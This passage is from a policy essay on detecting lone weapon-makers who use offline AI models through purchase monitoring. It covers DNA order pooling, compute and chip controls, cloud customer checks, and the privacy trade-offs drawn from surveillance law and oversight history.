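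Combining purchases of common supplies works much less well. Suppose that 60% of dangerous people and 20% of harmless customers buy each of three ordinary items. Each purchase multiplies the odds that the buyer is dangerous by 3, so if the purchases were independent, all three together would multiply the odds by 27. But they are not independent, because anybody who sets up a laboratory buys all three, and a database of everything that laboratories buy would mostly identify new laboratories. If half of dangerous people and 15% of harmless customers buy all three items, the combined factor is only 3.3, barely more than for one item.

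So it makes more sense to pool concerns about customers than records of every sale. Refusals, unanswered questions and inconsistent explanations are rare among honest customers, and each already reflects someone's judgement. There would also be far fewer records, which would help protect privacy and leave staff less to read.

DNA orders are a partial exception, because suppliers may need to compare orders that none of them would flag alone. IFP says that early work has begun on an industry-wide clearinghouse for this, and that getting companies to cooperate is as much of a challenge as the technology. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the American government, has written a report on the idea, and Sentinel Bio shares the report on request. The clearinghouse would have to examine many harmless orders to find a dangerous combination, so it would raise more concerns about confidentiality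 than a list of refusals.

Pooling records also depends on recognising the same customer at different businesses. A shared credential would help, and Sentinel Bio is supporting work on one that researchers could use with AI companies as well as biotech suppliers. An AI company could then give a verified virologist more detailed answers than it gives the public. Someone who runs a model offline would not need the credential to get detailed answers, but would still have to show it, or explain why they don't have one, when buying a pathogen or hiring a laboratory.

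### Who would hold the combined data

The proposals differ on who should receive the information. The Arms Control Association wants a secure central record of every sequence that benchtop machines make, so that someone can check past jobs when scientists identify new sequences of concern, but it leaves open who should run the record. It also wants machine sales reported to a government agency such as the health department. IFP's clearinghouse would serve the industry, while under NSTM-6 flagged DNA orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI.

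A police agency can act on what it finds and compare it with other intelligence. But companies may hesitate to give the police information about customers who are probably innocent, and foreign suppliers may refuse to give it to another country's police. Both might be more willing to share it with an independent clearinghouse. The clearinghouse would need secure systems, a steady income and staff who understand biology, and somebody would have to decide when a concern was serious enough to pass on.

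Verified screeners could end up with much of the combined data even if nobody plans it. One screener may serve many suppliers and machines, so it could notice patterns across all of them if it receives customers' identities along with the sequences. That would be convenient, but a private company would then know a great deal about its clients' research, and two competing screeners would each see only part of the data.

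It would probably be best for sellers to keep ordinary sales records themselves and send only unresolved concerns to a small independent office. The office would compare these concerns, ask sellers for more information when several involved the same customer, and refer serious cases to the police. It should also delete concerns that prove mistaken, or a researcher could keep losing access to supplies because of one confused email years earlier.

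## Chips, computers and cloud computing

If a check on computer sales could identify people who run powerful AI models at home, the authorities would not have to wait for one of them to order DNA or chemicals. Governments already try to track the most advanced AI chips, mainly to keep them out of China, which provides some evidence of how well such tracking works. But those controls concern large numbers of chips, and a lone weapon-maker may need only one chip.

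### Training a model and running it

Developers train a leading model on thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far less computing. By a common approximation, training needs about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, and running the model needs about two per parameter for each token it processes. For a model with N parameters, D tokens of training text and a user who processes T tokens:

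computing for training / computing for use = (6 × N × D) / (2 × N × T) = 3 × D / T

For given amounts of text, the ratio between the computing needed to train a model and the computing needed to run it does not depend on the model's size. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens and a user processes 10 million, which would take a person about 500 hours to read, training took 4.5 million times as much computing as the user's processing. Further training of a finished model also takes little computing, about three times as much as running the model on the same amount of text.

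A system that detects large amounts of computing can find developers, but it would have to be millions of times more sensitive to find individual users.

### What hardware an offline user needs

Memory is often the main limit on local use, because the machine has to hold the model's parameters:

memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Users often compress each parameter to four bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. A model with 30 billion parameters then takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes, so its user would have to buy a much more expensive machine or rent one.

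In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card that cost less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, in Epoch's data, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from July 2025 scored 53 on a general index of ability, against 52 for OpenAI's o1, which was released almost eight months earlier. The Qwen model was slightly behind o1 on three other measures.

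If the same lag holds in December 2026, a gaming card can now run a model equivalent to the best closed models from some time between December 2025 and June 2026. Even the best closed models of December 2025 are newer than those that novices used in the Active Site trial. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

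Equally capable models can also run on increasingly ordinary hardware. In Epoch's data, a DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters scored 41 on the general index in January 2025. Four months later, a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters scored 42 and did about as well as the larger model on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. The smaller model needs a quarter of the memory, so many more computers can run it.

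The number of people who own a suitable machine is probably in the low millions. If 100 million people worldwide have a gaming computer and 1–3% of them have a top graphics card, one to three million people own such a card. These inputs are guesses, and the total leaves out office workstations and laptops with large memories. Even so, the estimate would have to be a hundred times too high to be close to the number of people who order DNA.

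In the earlier example, five people in a country of 300 million are trying to make a weapon. If 500,000 residents own a top graphics card, including three of the five, about one owner in 167,000 is dangerous. If all five were among 20,000 specialised buyers, the figure would be one in 4,000. The shop also has no useful question to ask. Most customers could truthfully say they want the card to play games, and the rest could plausibly say the same, so any check would flag dangerous and harmless buyers at about the same rate. When those rates are equal (d = f in the earlier formula), the dangerous share of flagged buyers is the same as the base rate, so the check doesn't help to find dangerous buyers.

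### The theory of governing computing power

The argument for controlling AI through its hardware is much stronger for developers than for a single offline user. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", with an extremely concentrated supply chain. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) quotes this description and argues that small and open models weaken it. Each property looks very different when the user is one person working offline.

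| Property | A large training run | One person with a gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Fills a data centre and uses a great deal of electricity | Uses less electricity than a kettle |
| Excludable | Sellers can refuse an order for thousands of chips | Shops sell the card to anyone, and many people already have one |
| Quantifiable | The amount of computing gives a rough idea of what the model can do | The amount of computing does not indicate what the person asks |
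| Few suppliers | A few companies design and make the chips | A few companies make the cards, but countless shops and private owners sell them |

The only remaining advantage for monitoring is that manufacturing is still somewhat concentrated. A chipmaker could in principle build a restriction into every new card, as the American DNA policy requires for new benchtop synthesizers. But harmful use would be harder to detect than in DNA screening, which can compare a sequence with a list, because a graphics card performs much the same arithmetic whether the user asks about a virus or a recipe. The restriction would also not cover the millions of cards already in people's homes.

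This does not really refute Sastry and colleagues, who acknowledge that governing computing power "is not the whole story of AI governance". The properties of computing power they describe explain why a government might watch data centres, but it would be a mistake to extend the argument to everyone who buys a computer.

### What a cloud provider can learn

Someone without a suitable machine can rent one over the internet. The rental company deals with a customer, takes a payment and has a record of use, so rented computing is the most promising place to apply know-your-customer rules to AI hardware.

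In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) traces the rule to a January 2021 executive order about foreign cyberattacks. The Bureau compares the programmes to checks in other industries. According to the National Law Review, providers would also have to report any foreign customer they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

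The reporting duty would cover a foreign company that rented thousands of chips to train a model, but not a person who rented one machine to run a finished model. It was also meant to address cyberattacks, not biological or chemical weapons. To make the rule useful against weapon-makers, the department would have to change both what providers look for and whom they identify.

The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that the proposal's definition of a provider ignored "market realities" about access to customer information, and that the standard for a compliant programme was too vague. The group has an interest in avoiding the cost, but its first objection is serious, because a provider that sells through a reseller may know only the reseller and not the user.

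AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the rule on cloud customer checks as proposed and not enacted, though people often discuss such checks as if they were already law. Its entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, is based on a copy from March 2025. The binding American rules of 2026 are narrower. In January, the government made customer checks a condition of certain chip exports to China. The buyer must use "rigorous" procedures to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

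Even a good identity check gives a provider only part of the picture.

| How a person uses an open model | Identity | Amount of computing | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a company that hosts the model | Usually known | Known | Known if the company keeps logs |
| On a rented machine | Known if the provider checks | Known | Not normally known |
| On their own machine | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

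A renter who runs a model for an hour each evening looks like a student, a programmer or a small business. The provider could confirm the person's name and still have no reason to suspect them. Like bank records, rental records would be more useful once police had identified a suspect and could ask providers whether and when that person had rented a machine.

Customer checks could still delay anonymous access to the largest open models. If those models trail the best closed ones by about four months (Epoch AI's average for early 2026) and models that fit on a gaming card trail by 6 to 12 months, someone who avoids the cloud and owns only a gaming card would wait two to eight months longer for the same ability. That delay could matter when progress is rapid. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of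 the coding and agentic tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue.

Anyone willing to pay for a bigger machine can avoid the delay. Checks would also push some privacy-minded customers, most of them harmless, to buy their own hardware. Cloud providers would then no longer have even payment records for these customers.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until recently, American export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not the rental of the same chips in another country. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a 2009 official opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export.

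A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to bring controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places, and it applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the original sale.

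The threshold for a large amount is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. Someone who rented eight H100s to run a very large open model would use about 1% of the threshold. The rule would not apply to an American or European renter.

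To comply, a data centre has to find out who owns its large customers and add up the computing it provides to them, including across linked sites. It does not have to find out what they use the computing for, which seems reasonable for a rule meant to slow down Chinese AI developers. The threshold is also high enough that ordinary customers face no new questions. This shows that a government can monitor large-scale computing without monitoring everyone who uses a computer.

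### What chip smuggling shows about detection

Advanced AI chips ought to be among the easiest products to track, because one company, Nvidia, dominates the market, each chip is expensive, and the US government has treated their sale to China as a national security matter since 2022. Yet on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China this way. According to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026), Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

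Nobody at the hearing learned how many chips had gone missing. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, considers this the most important question and calls Huang's answers evasive. In an earlier private interview with House investigators, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the committees' count in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Whether he lacked the information or withheld it, there is no reliable total from which to calculate a detection rate. Known smuggling cases alone are not enough to calculate one, just as foiled bomb plots are not, because they leave out the cases that nobody detected.

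Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. According to McGuire, it had no customers and no experience running data centres when it became a certified Nvidia partner in November 2023. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, then raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but the company continued to receive Nvidia chips from other companies. Investigators have not yet established what Nvidia knew.

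A bank would probably have asked how such a small company could make such large purchases. Incentives may explain the difference. Reporting a customer can cost a bank little more than the paperwork, whereas a chip seller that has to turn a customer away loses the profit on the sale. If that profit is $200 million and the expected penalty for supplying a smuggler is $2 billion, refusing makes financial sense only when the seller thinks the chance of wrongdoing is above 10%, whereas the bank in the earlier example reported at a chance of one in 50,000.

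McGuire concludes that the case shows the risks of leaving export enforcement to private companies. Those risks apply to any purchase monitoring that relies on sellers, but they are greatest where a single customer brings in a lot of money. A DNA supplier earns very little from one gene order, so it has less reason to overlook a warning sign and may be more inclined to refuse too many people.

Resale is a more general problem. Huang argued that he could not be held responsible for the companies that bought Nvidia's chips from its customers. If each sale in a chain has a 90% chance of leaving an accurate record, the chance of tracing a chip through three sales is about 73%. Gaming cards also change hands between private individuals, who usually keep no records.

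### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would try to track chips themselves instead of relying on sales records. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. Under that version, the government would have to require, within a year of enactment, a security mechanism for covered chips exported or transferred abroad, to verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be physical or built into the chip's hardware or software.

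Options for tracking chips include inspections, company declarations and location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the message and answer together take 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. This can confirm a chip's approximate region, but not its street address.

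The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives privately told him the company could implement them. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Both sides have an interest in the answer, so a public trial on a few thousand chips would be more convincing than either side's claims.

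Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues persuasively that operators could prepare for the bill's inspections, because it calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced. Random inspections work well when many chips are missing. If a data centre should have 10,000 chips but 5% are gone, an inspector who checks for 60 of the 10,000 at random has a 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If only one chip is gone, the chance is 0.6%.

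Negotiators are considering adding the bill to the annual defence act. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, signalled support for a group of chip measures on the day of Huang's testimony. McGuire expects Congress to pass three measures by the end of the year. They include the AI Overwatch Act, which would write into law, for at least 18 months, limits on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

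None of this would help find a person running a model at home. The Chip Security Act's requirement covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. It is meant to find chips in the wrong place, but a weapon-maker's graphics card would be in the house of the person who lawfully bought it.

### Where monitoring computing power would help

The models available to an offline user come from a small number of large training runs. A government couldn't identify the user by monitoring those runs, but it could learn which developers are about to produce a powerful model. It could then require tests for biological and chemical risks before release, or ask the developer to filter the most dangerous material from the training data. A few developers are also much easier to supervise than millions of graphics card owners.

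This works only where the government has authority over the developer, and most of the best open models come from Chinese developers. Export controls may slow those developers down, but nobody knows how large the gap between Chinese and American models would be without the controls. The November rule also removed an export-control category for AI model weights that the previous administration created in January 2025.

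A fixed threshold for large training runs will catch less over time. Kembery cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level halves about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. A model that takes 1,000 chips to train today would take about 140 in two years, or between 40 and 280 across that range. It would take about seven after five years at the central rate. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would gradually move from watching a few large companies to watching universities, small businesses and eventually hobbyists. Kembery acknowledges that progress may slow before then.

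Monitoring is also useful when someone rents computing to run a finished model on a very large scale. Someone who runs thousands of AI agents at once, for example to attack computer networks, needs far more computing than someone who wants advice on a laboratory procedure. If a new customer with no obvious business suddenly rented hundreds of chips, the provider could notice and ask for an explanation. Few customers make purchases like that, so staff could examine each one properly.

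Against a lone weapon-maker, measuring computing power may be most useful for estimating how much time is left to prepare. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that without intervention, the risks of today's best models will eventually come from open models on consumer hardware. Epoch's lag suggests roughly when. If a closed model released in December 2026 gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, an open model on a gaming card could offer similar help between June and December 2027. The American policy on DNA screening comes into full force in October 2027, so even a short delay to it could leave the physical checks unfinished when that happens.

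## What purchase monitoring costs in privacy and liberty

To finish the physical checks in time, governments will have to decide quickly what sellers may record about their customers and who else may see it. Nearly all of those customers are harmless. As its supporters say, purchase monitoring generally intrudes on them much less than mass surveillance would, but how much less depends on the product and on how a government writes the rules.

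### Five points of comparison

The American programme that collected telephone records in bulk is probably the best-documented case of mass surveillance in a democracy. The National Security Agency (NSA) began it after the attacks of September 2001, and from 2006 ran it under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which considers the government's surveillance requests in secret. The public learned of it in June 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked to the press. The main official account is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism measures.

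The table compares that programme with the European rules on explosives precursors and the American policy on DNA orders.

| | Bulk phone records | European explosives rules | American DNA policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recorded | Most Americans | Business buyers of restricted chemicals | Customers of certified suppliers |
| Sensitivity of the data | Who called whom, when and for how long | Identity, line of business and intended use | Identity, and possibly the sequence |
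| Suspicion required | None to collect, some to search | None to record a sale, some to report it | None to record an order, a flag to report it |
| Who holds the records | The NSA, for five years | Each seller, for 18 months | Each supplier, for at least eight years |
| How an error is corrected | Hardly at all, because the programme was secret | The buyer can explain, and a refused licence applicant can appeal | The customer can explain the order |

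Purchase monitoring differs from mass surveillance most clearly in the number of people it records, but not every kind records only a few. A log of a common household purchase such as cold medicine can cover a large part of the population, even if it holds only one fact about each person.

The phone records did not include what anyone said, but PCLOB still considered them revealing because the circumstances of a call can suggest its content. A single chemical purchase usually reveals less. However, buying a medicine can indicate an illness, and a DNA order may show what a company is working on years before it publishes anything.

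The NSA needed no suspicion to collect a phone record, but before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find reasonable suspicion that it was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then see that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had contact with 100 others and none overlapped, a single search would reach about a million people. A flagged DNA order normally exposes one customer and perhaps a few colleagues.

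The NSA also held the phone records itself. PCLOB argued that collecting a whole nation's calling records shifts the balance of power between the state and its citizens, since the government can compel and prosecute people. A seller can refuse an order but can't imprison anyone. Records scattered among sellers are also harder to misuse all at once, although a small shop may protect its files less well than an intelligence agency.

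Purchase monitoring has a smaller advantage in correcting errors. A customer can answer a seller's questions but may never learn that the seller has sent a report to the police. Another agency may then act on a mistake the customer doesn't know about.

### What the phone records achieved

PCLOB, which had access to classified briefings and documents, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. The programme had not directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years, it had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

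Attacks are rare, so a lack of successes is weaker evidence that the programme was ineffective than it may seem. Suppose there were ten serious plots in those seven years and the programme had a 10% chance of making the difference in each. The chance of no successes would then be 35%. If the programme had a 50% chance per plot, the chance of no successes would be only about 1 in 1,000. But PCLOB also looked at investigations, which are much more common than plots, so its conclusion of "minimal value" is fairly secure.

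The records did give investigators more leads about the contacts of people they already suspected, but this largely duplicated what the FBI was already doing. They also helped show that some foreign plots had no American connection. PCLOB questioned whether Americans should accept the collection of all their calling records for help in cases that posed no threat to the United States.

PCLOB found no evidence that officials had deliberately abused the programme, and it attributed the rule violations to the programme's complexity and scale. However, it expected the programme to discourage lawful speech and association even without abuse. Sources might avoid calling journalists, and members of controversial organisations might avoid calling those organisations, if they know that the government keeps a record of every call.

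### Other programmes have a better record

Evidence beyond that one programme suggests that mass surveillance can work. In the *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), David Anderson, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, examined four powers that the British government wanted Parliament to put into a new law. After studying numerous examples, he found a proven operational case for the three powers that the intelligence agencies already used: bulk interception, bulk acquisition of communications data, and bulk personal datasets. He found a distinct but not yet proven case for the fourth, bulk equipment interference.

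Anderson also considered whether the agencies could have obtained the same results in other ways. Sometimes they could, but the alternatives would often have been less effective, more dangerous, slower, more labour-intensive or even more intrusive. For example, an informant inside a group of friends may learn much more about harmless people than a database search would.

Liberty, a British civil liberties group, replied that Anderson had assessed whether the powers were useful, not whether they were necessary. The review's remit also excluded whether the powers were desirable and what safeguards they should have. Proof that mass surveillance is operationally useful is therefore only part of an argument for it, and the American phone programme lacked that proof.

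Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a mixed record. It lets the government obtain calls, emails and messages from American companies when the target is a foreigner believed to be abroad. This is narrower than collecting everyone's records, but it still captures the communications of Americans in contact with the targets. According to NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026), officials say that Section 702 contributes to over 60% of the intelligence briefing the president receives each day.

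The FBI also searches the collected data for Americans, and there is much weaker evidence that this is useful. It ran close to five million of these searches between 2019 and 2022, according to extracts from a 2023 PCLOB report compiled by the Brennan Center. The board found little justification of their value, whereas the government could show the value of the programme as a whole. But in April 2026 the board's staff warned that the FBI now searches for Americans less often and might miss threats as a result, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

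Narrower legal rules can still allow a government to collect many records. Congress replaced the bulk phone programme with one that did not collect in bulk, but according to a later PCLOB report, the NSA still received 434 million call records in 2018, including duplicates, covering more than 19 million phone numbers. A government that introduces purchase monitoring should publish how many people it records, rather than rely on the claim that the monitoring is targeted.

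None of these programmes was designed to detect a lone person using an offline AI model. Communications records are useful for finding networks, but a person who works alone this way may contact nobody. That person still has to buy materials, so for this threat a few kinds of sales record may be more informative than a much larger collection of calls and emails.

### Whether the law treats a purchase as private

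The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, which generally means police need a warrant to search. However, the third-party doctrine leaves many business records unprotected. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cancelled cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank and so took the risk that the bank would pass it on. In 1979 the court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials.

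*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for mobile phone location records. The court held that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of these records from a phone company. It reasoned that the records reveal far more about a person's life than bank slips do, and that people do not really choose to share them, because it is hard to take part in modern society without a phone.

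On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court extended the exception in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had no suspect in the 2019 robbery of a Virginia credit union, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant. It required Google to hand over data about phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. The court held that this was a search, even though the first request covered only an hour and users had switched on the tracking themselves. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

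Under the two tests in *Carpenter*, an ordinary sales record looks more like a bank slip than a location history. One invoice reveals little, and a customer who orders a gene wants the supplier to read the order. Police could therefore probably obtain the record without a warrant under the Fourth Amendment, though another law might require one. A database of everything a person had bought for several years would be a harder case, because it could reveal their health, religion and politics.

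Courts are still divided over other digital records. Fallon, a lawyer writing about *Chatrie*, cites *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. But NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) argues that *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information. Justice Alito, dissenting, would have applied the doctrine to Google's location data too.

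*Chatrie* could matter for purchase monitoring when police start with a product instead of a person. A request for the names of everyone in a county who bought a certain chemical last month would work much like a geofence, since it would search many people's records to find one suspect. If courts required a warrant for this, police would have to show a judge why the records probably contained evidence of a crime. But the ruling concerned data that police demanded, and it did not decide what happens when a seller reports a strange order.

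European law has also restrained mass surveillance without ending it. Barez, Friend and colleagues note in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* that the European Court of Human Rights condemned Britain's bulk interception in 2018. By then Parliament had given the intelligence agencies bulk powers under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016. In 2024 a group of senior officials from EU member states and the European Commission made 42 recommendations, which Barez and colleagues see as a call to revive mass retention of communications data and create official back doors into encryption. The EU's rules on explosives precursors are modest compared with those proposals.

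### How suspicion falls on harmless people

The geofence search shows what can happen to bystanders when police look for a suspect in a large collection of records. Google first supplied data without names, the police narrowed the list, and Google then identified three people. Prosecutors charged one of them. The other two had apparently just been nearby. The police also received data showing people's trips to private homes, a school and a hospital.

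Purchase rules can make harmless people into offenders as well as suspects. Where exceeding the American limits on cold medicine was an offence, a parent with several sick children could break the law by accident. A fixed limit is easy to enforce, but the amount someone buys then counts as proof of intent. A seller who can ask questions, or an officer who must find other evidence of drug production, is less likely to mistake a harmless buyer for a criminal.

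Errors can be much worse when nobody has to justify them. Barez and colleagues describe a Chinese police platform in Xinjiang that combines cameras, wireless networks and checkpoints and flags "risky" people from their patterns of behaviour. They also cite secret risk scoring in democracies, including a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, and say that discriminatory features of such systems went undetected for years. These systems could flag people who had done nothing as specific as ordering a dangerous gene. Purchase monitoring could produce similar results if the list of monitored products were long enough and police counted each purchase towards a risk score.

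The burden is also likely to fall unevenly. Suppose a DNA supplier has 18,000 customers at universities and established companies, and 2,000 who are hobbyists or work in very small laboratories. Its checks wrongly flag 1% of the first group and 10% of the second, because hobbyists have no employer to confirm who they are. The supplier would then wrongly flag 180 established customers and 200 of the others. A tenth of its customers would receive more than half of the false alarms, which its overall false-positive rate of only 1.9% would hide.

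Researchers in poorer countries could face the same difficulty. Their institution may have no up-to-date website, their publications may not appear in the databases a supplier uses, and their order may need an export licence. When following up on a flagged customer costs about as much as the order is worth, the supplier saves money by refusing the order, much as banks do by closing accounts. Little published data seems to exist on how often suppliers refuse hobbyists or foreign laboratories in this way. Suppliers could collect it cheaply by recording the reason for each refusal and asking refused customers whether they found another source.

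These customers matter for security as well as fairness. A laboratory that can't buy genes for a local virus may be slower to develop a test for it. Governments could help by paying for the follow-up or by designating an office to vouch for people without a well-known employer.

### Screening an order without reading it

Encryption can keep sequence screening from exposing everyone's research. In one standard approach, the supplier's software converts a stretch of the ordered DNA, x, into a number, h(x). It then chooses a random number, r, and sends the screener h(x)ʳ. The screener has its own secret number, k, and returns h(x)ʳᵏ. The supplier removes r and is left with:

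h(x)ᵏ

The screener has already converted each dangerous sequence, y, into h(y)ᵏ. If one of these numbers equals h(x)ᵏ, the order contains a match. The calculations use a form of arithmetic in which raising a number to a secret power is easy but working out that power is impractical. So the screener learns nothing about x from the number it receives, and the supplier can compare results without seeing a readable list of dangerous sequences.

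This protects a customer from the screener but not from the supplier, which must know the sequence to make it and can also see who the customer is. The benefit is greater for the owner of a benchtop synthesizer, who can make harmless DNA without revealing it to any other company.

If about 1.3% of orders match, as the British cost estimates suggest, encryption can keep the other 98.7% unreadable to the screener. A person still has to review the matches, and some will go to the authorities, so encryption doesn't protect harmless customers whose work looks dangerous.

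Protecting privacy can also make detection harder. A screener that never sees ordinary orders can't compare those from different suppliers, so it might miss a danger that no single order reveals. It could develop a way to compare encrypted orders, but this would make the system more complicated and harder to check. It may be better to accept this gap in detection than to give one company a readable record of most of the world's DNA orders.

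### Credentials, deletion dates and warrants

The shared credential that IFP suggests could also reduce how much each seller has to know. A university could give a virologist a digital certificate showing that the holder may order certain sequences, without revealing the holder's passport details or home address to suppliers. The certificate could show each supplier a different customer number, so suppliers couldn't combine their records.

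That last feature would also keep them from noticing that several companies had refused the same person. One compromise would be to let only the issuer connect the different numbers when a supplier reports a concern. But that would give the issuer considerable power. If it revoked a researcher's credential by mistake, the researcher might lose access to every supplier at once, so the issuer should have to give reasons and hear appeals quickly. Somebody would also have to issue credentials to people who don't belong to a university or company.

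Deletion dates limit how much data exists to steal or misuse:

records held = sales per year × years kept

At a million orders a year, an eight-year retention rule means that sellers hold eight million records at any time, while the 18-month rule for explosives would mean 1.5 million. However, a seller's deletion date does not affect a report that the police have already copied. The law should set a separate deletion date for reports that investigators have cleared, because these have much less value and can do more harm to the person named in them.

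Data is safer when nobody holds it all in one place. In July 2025, Google began storing location histories on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for them. Sellers can't do the same if regulators expect them to keep records, but they can avoid collecting information they don't need. For example, a supplier that has confirmed a customer's identity may need to keep only a note that it did so, not a copy of the passport.

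A warrant requirement would work best for searches of old sales records. Police would have to persuade a judge before getting all of one customer's orders, or the names of everyone who bought a product. Requiring a warrant before a seller could report a suspicious order would make little sense, because the seller's report often gives police the grounds to ask for a warrant.

Warrants are also a slow way to correct errors. The robbery in *Chatrie* took place in 2019, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2026. According to NC Criminal Law, the ruling will probably not help Chatrie himself, because courts usually admit evidence that police collected in good faith under a warrant. A researcher who needs DNA for an experiment next month would be helped more by a complaints office that has to answer within a week.

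### Who checks the system

Outside auditors can discover things that the people under surveillance can't. PCLOB could establish that the phone programme had achieved very little only because its members could read classified files. It also concluded that Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act did not give the programme an adequate legal basis. Section 215 allowed the FBI to obtain business records relevant to an investigation, but the NSA was collecting nearly all call records from certain companies before anyone knew which would be relevant.

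The board's history shows that this safeguard is fragile. It had no members from early 2008 until August 2012, so it could not review a programme that was recording most Americans' calls. Its full-time chairman took office on 29 May 2013, a week before the first newspaper story about the programme.

Oversight is weak again. PCLOB normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight, but it had only one when its staff endorsed Section 702 in April 2026. President Trump had fired two members without cause, according to *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026), and the resulting court case could affect other agencies. *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (Laperruque, 2026) accuses the administration of unlawfully withholding a surveillance court ruling that criticised its conduct.

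Purchase monitoring should be easier to audit than an intelligence programme, since much of it happens in ordinary companies. An auditor could publish the number of people recorded, the share of reports that investigators cleared, the number of refusals, and how often customers won their appeals. None of these figures would help a weapon-maker, though the auditor would need to keep the weaknesses of particular sellers confidential. The auditor should also have a budget and members that the government can't easily remove. A panel of independent technical experts would be useful too. Anderson recommended one for Britain's bulk powers because rapid changes in technology could make an old judgement about intrusiveness wrong.

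### Replacement, addition or expansion

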